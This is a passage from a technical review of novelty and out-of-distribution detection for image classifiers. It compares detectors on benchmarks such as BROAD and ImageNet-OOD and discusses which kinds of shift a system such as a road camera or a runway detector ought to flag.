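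They argue that a generative theory must be incomplete. If someone defines the starting worlds and an enumerable set of transformations, the worlds they can produce form a closed world, and something from outside it could still appear. For example, a simulator that can add any of 1,000 animals at any of 50 places has 50,000 ways to add one animal, but none of them puts a traffic light on a truck.

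The argument is correct about generators, but a similar limit applies to the implicit framework. $D_w$ can compare only what someone has chosen to record in the world state $w$. If $w$ records only object types, the dissimilarity for the traffic light on the truck is 0, and it won't count as novel at any threshold. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too early what matters to a task. They also accept that a generative theory can be consistent with their definitions, so the two approaches differ less than the claim about closed worlds implies.

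Langley later argued, in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022), that an agent can adapt quickly only if something limits the explanations it has to consider. He added that the phrase "open-world learning" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained, a view he considers unrealistic. He doesn't name Boult and colleagues in this criticism.

Molineaux and colleagues raise another objection to definitions based on experience. If two companies test their road cameras on kangaroos, but one camera was trained in Australia, the kangaroo is novel only to the other camera, and the companies haven't tested the same novelty. Molineaux and colleagues therefore define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Under this definition, adding kangaroos to the road is the same novelty for both cameras.

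Their definition makes tests comparable, but it can't identify which camera needs attention. *NovelGym* (2024), a simulated environment for testing agents, combines the two ideas. It defines transformations of the environment, each of which may be a novelty for some agents and not for others. If the layout of a room is reversed, an agent that relies on a fixed map encounters something new, while an agent that measures its surroundings with a laser scanner may not. Researchers can use transformations to build a test and an experience-based definition to interpret the results.

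### Who supplies the dissimilarity function?

The obvious objection to the framework is that what counts as novel depends entirely on the dissimilarity function. Boult and colleagues concede that only an oracle with access to $D_w$ and the full experience can determine whether a world state is truly novel, and that an agent won't have the true $D_o$ because that is what it is trying to learn. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure is as hard to find as a perfect classifier.

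The framework also places very few restrictions on the function. For any list of scenes that an agent has never met, we can set $D_w$ to 1 for scenes on the list and 0 for all others, with a threshold of 0.5. The definition of world novelty then picks out exactly the listed scenes. The framework can therefore express all four kinds of novelty, but it can also express any other selection of unseen scenes. Boult and colleagues acknowledge this, referring to "theories" of novelty in the plural and stating that every task has infinitely many. Liu and colleagues' definitions leave the choice of score and threshold just as open.

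Boult and colleagues reply that with a formal theory, people have to specify each item or leave it out on purpose. For example, if the two teams that disagree about whether a Dalmatian is novel each say only that their system "detects novel images", their disagreement stays hidden. Once they write down their dissimilarity functions, they can see that one gives 0 for two breeds of dog and the other gives a positive number. This shows them that they have set different tasks and that comparing their detectors' scores would be misleading.

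This is a good reason for test designers to use the framework. They have labels and can act as the oracle, as Prijatelj and colleagues did with handwriting. The framework is less useful to someone building a detector, who still has to find a measure that works on images without knowing what is in them.

The framework would be more than a vocabulary if its predictions turned out to be correct. Boult and colleagues predict that novelty will be harder to handle when the world and observation measures disagree. They also expect trouble when an image could have many labels but the dataset gives it only one, especially if that label refers to a small part of the picture. Li and colleagues' detectors had trouble with ImageNet photographs of several objects, which fits the second prediction. But they weren't testing the framework, and people could have expected the same result without it.

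Two members of the original group have since simplified the framework. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, replace the separate spaces for the world, the observation and the agent with one general template. It consists of a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. One can use the template once or several times and connect the copies with functions, such as the one that turns a street into a photograph. In the simplest case, an event $x$ is novel at time $t$ if it is outside the set of known events $X_t$:

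$$\mathbf{1}(X_t,x)=\begin{cases}1 & x\in X_t\quad\text{(known)}\\ 0 & x\notin X_t\quad\text{(novel)}\end{cases}$$

The revision also deals with how much evidence an agent needs before it can call something novel. Suppose the only known sequences are 0011 and 0110, and a new sequence arrives one digit at a time. After the first digit, 0, both are still possible. A second digit of 1 rules out 0011, and a third digit of 0 rules out 0110, so the agent knows the sequence is novel before seeing the fourth. Until the third digit arrives, the answer is undetermined, a third possibility that the 2020 definitions lack. For random processes, the agent can't rule out a hypothesis with certainty, so the paper uses probabilities and thresholds instead.

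For the road camera, this suggests waiting for more frames before deciding whether a distant shape is a pedestrian or something unknown. It still doesn't determine which differences between frames should count. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer let whoever uses the theory choose whether the dissimilarity measure separates every possible state or ignores changes irrelevant to the task.

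## Can one detector catch all four kinds?

A definition of novelty can leave the measure of difference open, but engineers have to choose one before they can build a detector. Most researchers then test their detectors only on new classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, tested 17 existing scores on a wider range of images. Their benchmark, BROAD, treats ImageNet photographs as ordinary and has 12 test sets in five groups:

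| Group | Test sets |
|---|---|
| New classes | Three collections of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| Adversarial perturbations | Two attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255 |
| Synthetic images | Pictures of ImageNet classes from two image generators |
| Corruptions | Blur, noise, snow and extreme brightness, each at the highest of five strengths |
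| Multiple labels | 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes |

They ran the tests on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer. These are some of the AUROCs for the transformer. The last row is their own detector, which combines eight scores:

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
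| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Each of the four existing scores did badly on at least one group. The Mahalanobis distance over all layers was the best of them on adversarial images and corruptions, but its AUROC on photographs with multiple labels was 0.26, much worse than guessing. In about three out of four pairs, it gave the photograph with several classes a lower novelty score than the ordinary one.

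Some individual results are much worse than the group averages. The energy score averaged 0.60 over four tests on adversarial images. It scored between 0.64 and 0.77 on three of them, but only 0.25 on the fourth, where a projected gradient descent attack targeted the same network that the detector used. That attack makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer, and the energy score treats confident answers as ordinary. On new classes, the energy score with the ResNet-50 was 0.91 on one collection and 0.42 on another.

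Even these adversarial results are probably too favourable, because the attacks were designed to fool the classifier and not the detector.

### Small features and large ones

Guille-Escuret and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the norm of the feature vector, $\|h(x)\|$, which measures how strongly the network's features respond overall. Images from new classes tend to have small norms because they lack many of the features the network has learned, while adversarial images may have unusually large ones. The CSI detector uses the norm in its score, which helps it detect new classes but could make it worse at detecting attacks.

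Suppose the norms for ordinary traffic follow a Gaussian with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The kangaroo has a norm of 4 and the perturbed hatchback has a norm of 16. A detector that flags norms below 6.7, the lowest 5% for ordinary traffic, catches the kangaroo but rates the hatchback as more ordinary than almost any real photograph. If the engineers reverse the score, the detector flags the hatchback and accepts the kangaroo.

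They could catch both by flagging norms that are too far from 10 in either direction. But they would then have to split the 5% of false alarms between the two sides, which would reduce the lower limit from 6.7 to 6.1, so they would miss a motorcycle with a norm of 6.5.

BROAD includes a similar score, the norm of the logits. On the ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.87 for blurred images and 0.13 for the attack on that network. Reversing the score would swap these two results, so it would still fail on one of them. For new classes the average AUROC was 0.53, which is close to chance.

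The choice of layer can cause a similar conflict. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activation in each of four successive blocks of a ResNet-18. New classes from the same dataset produced nearly normal activations in the early blocks and differed only in the later ones. Pictures of house numbers differed in the early blocks, which respond to edges and textures, but looked more normal in the later blocks.

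This may explain the two Mahalanobis results in the table. Including the earlier layers raised the AUROC for attacks and corruptions, which alter fine detail, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.89 for new classes. On the ResNet-50, they also helped with corruptions but hardly changed the result for new classes, so the size of the trade-off depends on the network.

### Combining eight scores into one

The ensemble by Guille-Escuret and colleagues treats the scores themselves as data. For each image, it collects the eight scores in a list $u(x)$. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the lists from correctly classified photographs, drawn from a set of 45,000 that they had held back. A new image counts as novel if its combination of scores is improbable:

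$$s(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{10}\pi_i\,\mathcal{N}\big(u(x);\mu_i,\Sigma_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the weight of each Gaussian, $\mu_i$ its mean and $\Sigma_i$ its covariance matrix. The fit needs no examples of novel images.

A detector that models the scores jointly can flag an image even when each score looks normal on its own. Suppose it fits one Gaussian to two scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.9. An image that scores 1.5 on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2.4 from the mean, while an image that scores 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other has a squared distance of 45. The limit that accepts 95% of ordinary images is 6.0, so the detector flags only the second image.

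The ensemble's average AUROC on the transformer was nearly 7 percentage points above that of the best single method. On the ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of 4.04 points over ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations. But SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, did better than ReAct in their results, and the ensemble's gain over SHE is only 1.94 points.

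The ensemble rarely beat the best single score within a group. This may be partly because scores that don't respond to a particular kind of novelty dilute the one that does. If an image lies 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on one score, its squared distance is 6.25, above the 5% limit of 3.84 for a single score. Adding three independent scores on which the image is exactly average leaves its squared distance at 6.25 but raises the limit to 9.49, so the image is no longer flagged.

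Computing the eight scores takes 11.5 times as long as classifying the image with the transformer alone. A faster version uses five scores that are quick to compute, adds 25% to the time and reaches an average AUROC of 0.83, so most of the benefit doesn't require the slower scores.

### How false alarms add up

Engineers could also keep the detectors separate and flag an image whenever any one of them does. If four detectors each flag 5% of ordinary inputs independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

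$$1-0.95^4\approx0.185$$

If the four detectors raised false alarms independently, the road camera would flag about 185 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, instead of the 50 that a single detector flags. The total would stay at 50 if all four always flagged the same photographs, and would reach 200 if no two ever flagged the same one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that some scores are strongly correlated on ordinary images, so real detectors would often flag fewer than 185.

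To bring the total back to 5%, the engineers could make each detector stricter, so that it flags only 1.27% of ordinary inputs, but it would then also miss more novel ones. Suppose a detector's scores for ordinary images follow a Gaussian, and its scores for kangaroos follow the same Gaussian shifted 2.5 standard deviations higher. The detector's AUROC is 0.96, and it flags 80% of kangaroos at the usual threshold but only about 60% at the stricter one. The other three detectors make up for this loss only if they also respond to kangaroos.

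### When covariate shift should raise an alarm

BROAD mixes several sources of difference in some of its test sets. Wang and colleagues tried to separate semantic from covariate shift. For semantic shift, they used the unknown ImageNet classes that Vaze and colleagues had sorted by similarity to the known ones. For covariate shift, they used corrupted photographs and the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R. A normally trained ResNet-50 had these AUROCs:

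| Score | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Dissimilar new classes | Similar new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Largest logit | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The three scores are practically equal on new classes and differ mainly on renditions. Wang and colleagues recommend the largest logit and energy because both depend on the overall size of the features, but they didn't test adversarial images. In BROAD, when attacks targeted the network in use, the same two scores did worse than guessing on images made with projected gradient descent, but not on those made with the other attack.

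When Wang and colleagues trained with photographs of places as outliers, the largest logit's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.82 for dissimilar new classes but fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for renditions.

Whether that fall is a loss depends on what the detector is for. A painting of a lighthouse has a correct label in ImageNet, so a user may want the classifier to label it without an alarm. "Full-spectrum" benchmarks therefore count such images as ordinary, and a detector loses points for flagging them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the best method under this rule was a version of ASH, which removes many of the network's weaker activations before computing a score.

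Suppose one in five of the road camera's ordinary inputs is a drawing of a vehicle, and the drawings all score higher than the photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs must then accept three-quarters of the drawings. It will also accept any kangaroo that scores below those drawings. Sensitivity to drawings leads to a high AUROC in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but here it makes new classes harder to detect. Wang and colleagues recognize this tension and propose a new measure, outlier-aware accuracy, to account for it.

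### Newer comparisons

The experiments above use detectors from 2024 or earlier. Newer detectors have changed the rankings, but none is a clear winner, and in 2025 Tamang and colleagues were still calling for a model that handles every type of shift.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 methods on BROAD and on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks. A method's rank could change greatly depending on which dataset supplied the ordinary data, even when the task was always to detect new classes. ASH ranked first when the ordinary data was a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but 17th when it was CIFAR-10.

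Mondal and colleagues' theory suggests that this happens because the best way to reshape a network's features depends on the assumed distribution of the novel ones. Many recent detectors reshape features before computing the energy, for example by capping large values or removing small ones. Mondal and colleagues derive the best reshaping from the distributions of both ordinary and novel features. Removing small values, for instance, suits novel features with more extreme values.

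Their own detector uses a reshaping function with seven adjustable numbers. They report that it was the only method in the top three on every dataset and network. This is better evidence of consistency than most detectors have, but they set the seven numbers using sample novel images, which engineers may not have.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, found as sharp a conflict as the one in BROAD. They compared attacks on ImageNet photographs with images from five other datasets:

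| Score | Attacks, AUROC | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| SCOPED | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| TASTE, extended version | 0.77 | 0.85 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of unusual features, and SCOPED uses a diffusion model. Each beat the other compared methods in one column but did worse than guessing in the other. TASTE, Kozyra and Reinert's own method, was second-best on attacks and had the best overall average.

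TASTE measures whether an input differs from the training data in a direction that affects the classifier. Its main term is

$$\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

The first factor points towards more probable inputs, and the second points in the direction that raises the classifier's output $f$ fastest. If the two directions are at right angles, the product is zero.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with a network that learns to compute $x_2-x_1$ on points drawn from a standard Gaussian around the origin. The points (7.1, 7.1) and (7.1, −7.1) are both about 10 units from the origin, so a density score rates them as equally novel. But the correct answer is 0 for the first point, the same as at the origin, and −14.2 for the second. For this Gaussian, $\nabla\log p(x)=-x$, and the gradient of $x_2-x_1$ is (−1, 1), so the main term equals $x_1-x_2$, which is 0 for the first point and 14.2 for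 the second.

A score like this could help the road camera ignore harmless changes and flag harmful ones. When Kozyra and Reinert tested it on handwritten digits, the score stayed near zero for sideways shifts, which didn't reduce accuracy, and rose for rotations, which did. It is less suited to detecting a kangaroo, which the camera should flag even if the classifier's output is insensitive to whatever makes the animal unusual.

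The images from other datasets may also have been easier to detect because Kozyra and Reinert enlarged them all to ImageNet's resolution. Enlarging a small picture blurs it, so a detector could have responded partly to the blur instead of the new content.

### Telling kinds of shift apart

A single score can also be too little information to act on. If a foggy street and a kangaroo both score 8, the score doesn't show whether the system should clean the image or call a person. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses this with DISC, which produces a list of measurements instead of one score.

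DISC adds noise to an image at several strengths and removes it with a diffusion model. It then compares the noisy and cleaned versions by their pixel values, structure, texture and other properties. Ten noise levels and six comparisons, for example, would give 60 numbers per image. Different shifts affect different numbers. With a model trained on butterflies, the structural comparison separated ordinary pictures from ones that were flipped or partly blacked out, while a comparison of perceptual features responded more strongly to CIFAR images.

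The tests used five families of unusual images for each type of ordinary data. With CIFAR-10 as ordinary, the families were adversarial images, flipped images, images with black pixels, butterflies and handwritten digits. The last two columns show how often each method identified the correct family, either by grouping similar images without labels or with a small network trained on labelled examples:

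| Ordinary data | Method | AUROC | Correct family, without labels | Correct family, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 0.64 | 19% | 19% |
| ImageNet | Ten existing scores together | – | 23% | 34% |
| ImageNet | DISC | 0.74 | 48% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 49% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten existing scores together | – | 49% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISC | 0.83 | 51% | 71% |

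Guessing among five equally common families would be right 20% of the time. On ImageNet, DISC identified the family far more often than the ten existing scores did together. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over them was within the margin of error, so keeping several existing scores instead of reducing them to one was enough to identify the family about as well as DISC. The Mahalanobis distance also had a slightly higher AUROC than DISC on CIFAR-10.

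A family in these tests is a particular dataset or alteration, which is narrower than a kind of novelty. For example, butterflies and handwritten digits are both new classes but count as different families. The small network needs labelled examples of every family, so it can't identify one that nobody anticipated. DISC is also slower than ordinary scores because the diffusion model has to clean each image several times.

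The paper supports its approach with a proof that any single score misses some changes. Suppose half the cars at every score are red and half are blue. If a new source of images had the same scores but three-quarters of its cars were red, no test that used only the score could detect the change. Nor could such a test detect a third source with the same scores and three-quarters blue cars, or distinguish it from the second.

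The proof constructs such sources for any score that different images can share. The same argument works for a list of 60 numbers if different images can share the list, so the proof doesn't show that a longer list is enough, and the evidence for DISC comes from the experiments.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these comparisons covers all four kinds of novelty. BROAD has no separate group for natural novel instances, but one of its control sets comes close. To check their multiple-label results, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs from the same source as the multiple-label images, COCO, each showing only one of the chosen ImageNet classes. Most scores were near chance on these, with energy at 0.57 on the transformer. That would be a good result for the road camera, because photographs of known classes from a new source shouldn't set off its detector.

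The largest gap is novel relations. BROAD's multiple-label photographs show known objects together, but they are difficult because more than one label is correct, not because the arrangement is unusual. A car beside a bicycle would belong in this group, even though that arrangement is common on roads. A truck with a traffic light lying in the back might belong there too, but a high score wouldn't show that the detector had responded to the light's position.

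Wang and colleagues come closer with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, which they count as covariate shift. The energy score separated these composites from ordinary bird photographs with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.75 on the dataset's two parts. But a detector might respond to the unfamiliar scenery or the pasted edges instead of the relation between the bird and its surroundings.

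A fair test would keep the objects and photographic style the same and change only how the objects are arranged. The factory images in MVTec LOCO do this for screws and breakfast boxes, but nobody has put such a set into BROAD alongside attacks, corruptions and new classes. To pass such a test, a detector needs a description of the scene or a map of its parts, and none of the 17 scores in BROAD uses either. Adding such a detector to the road camera as a fifth independent detector, at the usual threshold, would raise the camera's false-alarm rate from 18.5% to 22.6%.

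## Which kinds of novelty should a system flag?

A road camera with five independent detectors would flag more than a fifth of its ordinary photographs. Its engineers could avoid many of these false alarms by first deciding which inputs need a flag. Researchers give four different answers: new classes only, any marked shift, anything the classifier would get wrong, or anything outside the conditions the system is approved for.

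### Four answers

Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou and Ziwei Liu, who co-wrote the 2021 survey of OOD detection, argued in 2023 that classifiers should generalize to covariate shift, which leaves only new classes for a detector to flag. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), their reason is that generalization is the main goal of machine learning, so a classifier should recognize a known class however it looks. If the road camera flags every car in fog, it stops being useful whenever the weather changes. A system that learns new classes while in use also needs pictures of unfamiliar things, not blurred pictures of cars.

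Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, object that some covariate shifts make the task itself ill-posed, because the image no longer contains enough information to answer. Suppose mud on the lens hides everything but a strip of a car's roof. The correct label is still "car", but nobody could infer it from the picture. The camera might output "car" by luck, but they argue that this correct answer would still be untrustworthy. They describe covariate shifts as a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that invalidate the task, and accept that no universal boundary separates the two. Someone therefore has to decide, for each application, how severe a shift must be before the system flags it.

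Supporters of failure detection want to flag whatever the classifier would get wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, credit Guérin and colleagues with a clear version of this position, based on the model scope, which is the set of inputs that a given model handles correctly. Distance from the training data is at best a rough guide to that set, because a classifier can label a drawing of a car correctly and mislabel an ordinary truck. If the purpose of a flag is to prevent errors, the system should look for errors directly. But nobody can write the model scope down, since that would require the correct label of every possible image. The scope also changes whenever engineers retrain the model.

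The remaining answer, from safety engineering, is to flag whatever falls outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers specify it should work, such as daylight, dry roads and a certain range of speeds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* explains that claims about a system's safety hold only inside this domain. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, so the car has no safety guarantee there even if it happens to read the sign correctly. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the domain, although the model may not have learned it. This approach is practical because engineers can often check the domain's limits with a clock, a rain sensor or a satellite receiver, without interpreting the image. But if a car is designed to drive anywhere, nothing is outside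 its domain.

Suppose the road camera's approval covers clear weather on roads fenced against large animals. The four answers then give these verdicts:

| Input and the camera's label | New classes only | Any marked shift | Classifier errors | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered hatchback, "truck" | Accept | Depends on the measure | Flag | Accept |
| New car model, "car" | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
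| Kangaroo, "pedestrian" | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Truck carrying a traffic light, "truck" | Accept | Depends on the measure | Accept | Accept |
| Car in thick fog, "car" | Accept | Flag | Accept | Flag |

All four give the same results for the kangaroo and the new car model but differ on the other cases, so a detector that does well by one standard can do badly by another.

### A test with only new classes

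Finding out what detectors respond to requires new classes whose images otherwise look like the training images. In many test sets, the images differ in other ways too. A collection of textures, for instance, differs from ordinary photographs in style as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues also used, to separate style from content. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so both sets of photographs went through the same collection process.

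They then removed classes that might overlap with the original 1,000. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, which is already an ImageNet class. They dropped every class of living thing because the WordNet hierarchy links them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a broader term for cattle. They also removed classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins. After 20 hours of choosing classes and 6 hours of checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes. The set is unusually clean, but it has no animals, so it can't test how well a detector recognizes a new animal such as a kangaroo.

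Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table below gives average AUROCs for five of the scores. OpenImage-O is another collection of new classes, but from a different source. In the last column, the detector also has to flag the ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier mislabels:

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes and errors, ImageNet-OOD |
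|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

The nine newer scores beat maximum softmax probability by 3 to 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but none beat it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky suggest that the earlier gains came partly from differences in style. ViM tended to flag pictures that looked like textures, and ASH tended to flag ones that looked like text.

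The last two columns seem to conflict. The largest logit is slightly better than maximum softmax probability at finding new classes but almost 3 points worse once errors count too, even though the new classes are the same images. One can resolve this by splitting the ordinary photographs into those that the classifier labels correctly and those that it doesn't. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

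$$\text{AUROC}=a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where each term on the right compares one group of ordinary photographs with the new classes. For correctly labelled photographs, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.869 and the largest logit had 0.863. For mislabelled photographs, the figures were 0.547 and 0.618. At an accuracy of 76%, the first score's total is 0.76 × 0.869 + 0.24 × 0.547 ≈ 0.792, and the second's is about 0.804. The largest logit loses about half a point on the correctly labelled photographs and gains 1.7 points on the mislabelled ones. Its whole advantage comes from treating more of the classifier's mistakes as ordinary.

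Whether this is progress depends on what the detector is for. If the road camera mislabels an ordinary truck as a car, a detector of new classes should still accept the photograph, because trucks are a known class, while a detector of failures should flag it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky say that the largest logit behaves in the opposite way to what one wants for catching failures. They are right, but for detecting new classes its behaviour is a small improvement.

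The same pattern appears in video. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, trained networks to recognize actions and compared scores for detecting misclassified clips from known classes. Maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline, beat the energy score by 3 to 7 points of AUROC on three of four datasets, and the two were nearly equal on the fourth.

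### Flagging new classes also discards correct labels

A detector of new classes should leave familiar objects alone when they look unusual. To see how far detectors meet this requirement, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. They then counted how many correctly labelled images the detector also rejected:

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Drawings, toys and other renditions |
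|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Largest logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

Even the best score in the table rejected more than half of the corrupted photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the newer scores did worse. The renditions look less like the training images than the new classes do, but that explains only part of the result. ViM and the energy score still detected renditions more easily than new classes when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared the two at similar distances from ImageNet.

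A small change to one image can have the same effect. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich, and ViM scored the photograph as more ordinary than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but ViM scored the new version as more ordinary than only 61.6% of those images.

They also applied the detectors to networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no image should score as more novel than another. The detectors still rated blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as ordinary, while their results on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on simple image properties and the structure of the network.

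Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a sample of foreign images, doesn't resolve this conflict. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't address whether an input comes from a different distribution. An image of a car in fog is also unusual, so a network trained this way may become uncertain about cars it should recognize.

Outlier exposure doesn't help much with failure detection either. Liu, Dong and colleagues explain that it narrows the range of the network's confidence on ordinary images, which makes correct answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Their alternative creates training examples that resemble failures by swapping some of the features computed from the video with features computed from its motion, and trains the network to be less certain about the mixture. This method is aimed more directly at catching errors, but it requires at least two kinds of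 input.

### Ink on photographs of skin

Anthony and colleagues take their title from a psychology experiment. People who were counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. Anthony and colleagues asked whether detectors have a similar bias.

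In one study, researchers trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using about 25,000 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detection methods on photographs that did contain ink or colour charts, which they had sorted by colour. The Mahalanobis distance detected red ink better than green, purple and black ink, with an AUROC of 0.770 compared with 0.636, even though red is closer to the reddish brown of the lesions and so differs less from the training data. Across ink and charts, methods that use a network's hidden features lost an average of 7.1 points when the colour was unlike the lesion's, while methods based on the network's confidence lost 1.5.

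The charts might have differed in something other than colour, so the researchers recoloured them digitally. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.961 for charts in the colour of a lesion and 0.938 for charts in black. In an experiment with chest X-rays, the classifier had to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and its detector found bright squares on the images more easily than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images, the detector found dark squares more easily.

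The proposed explanation is that changes in ink colour tend to shift the features along the directions in which the features of ordinary skin photographs vary most. The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by the variance, so it discounts these shifts. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods, which supports the explanation.

The largest differences are less certain than they look. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone. The researchers also reported each method at the settings that worked best for each type of artefact, and engineers can't choose those settings before they have seen the artefact. When the Mahalanobis distance used features from a different layer, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple. The chart experiments use far more photographs and show the same bias, but for this method the effect is at most a few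 points.

The ink also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for purple and 9 for black. This is good evidence that a detector should not ignore every covariate shift, since the label set stayed the same but the classifier's answers became much less reliable. However, the amount an ink colour reduced accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how easily the Mahalanobis distance detected it, so flagging the shifts that current detectors pick up is a poor way to find the harmful ones.

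### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested three of the four aims together on a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks the operating domain by comparing the aircraft's position and angle with the limits of a normal approach. Another looks for marked shifts by measuring each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and edges, and rejects extreme values. The third looks for errors by comparing the detection network's final-layer values with those it produced for correct detections in training.

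The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated test pictures. The figures below are shares of all the pictures:

| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors remaining | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Marked shift | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors removed almost half the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another. But the monitors rejected 40.8% of the pictures, and rejecting the same number at random would have left errors on about 12.0% of the pictures, not much more than the 10.5% that the monitors left. Of the pictures that the operating-domain monitor rejected, 22% contained errors, which is close to the 20.2% among all pictures. Of those that the error monitor rejected, 38% contained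 errors, and it was the only monitor that picked out errors much better than chance.

The operating-domain monitor was still working as intended when it rejected correct results, because its purpose is to enforce a limit on use. If the safety argument doesn't cover an aircraft's approach angle, one correct runway detection at that angle doesn't extend the argument. Counting the errors the monitor catches is therefore not enough to evaluate it.

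The other two aims lead to different results on corrupted pictures. With moderate blur, the network was still right on 58% of the pictures, but the marked-shift monitor rejected every picture. The error monitor rejected only about a fifth of the pictures and missed most of the errors. Neither result would suit an aircraft that had to land in poor visibility. Dario and colleagues say that these monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

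### Why most flags are false when novelty is rare

Suppose the road camera takes 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show something that it should flag. Its detector catches 80% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. The number of flags is then

$$0.80\times100+0.05\times99{,}900=80+4{,}995=5{,}075$$

Only 80 of the 5,075 flags, or 1.6%, are right. A person who checks them all will look at about 62 ordinary photographs for each novel one. To make half the flags right without missing more novel inputs, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%.

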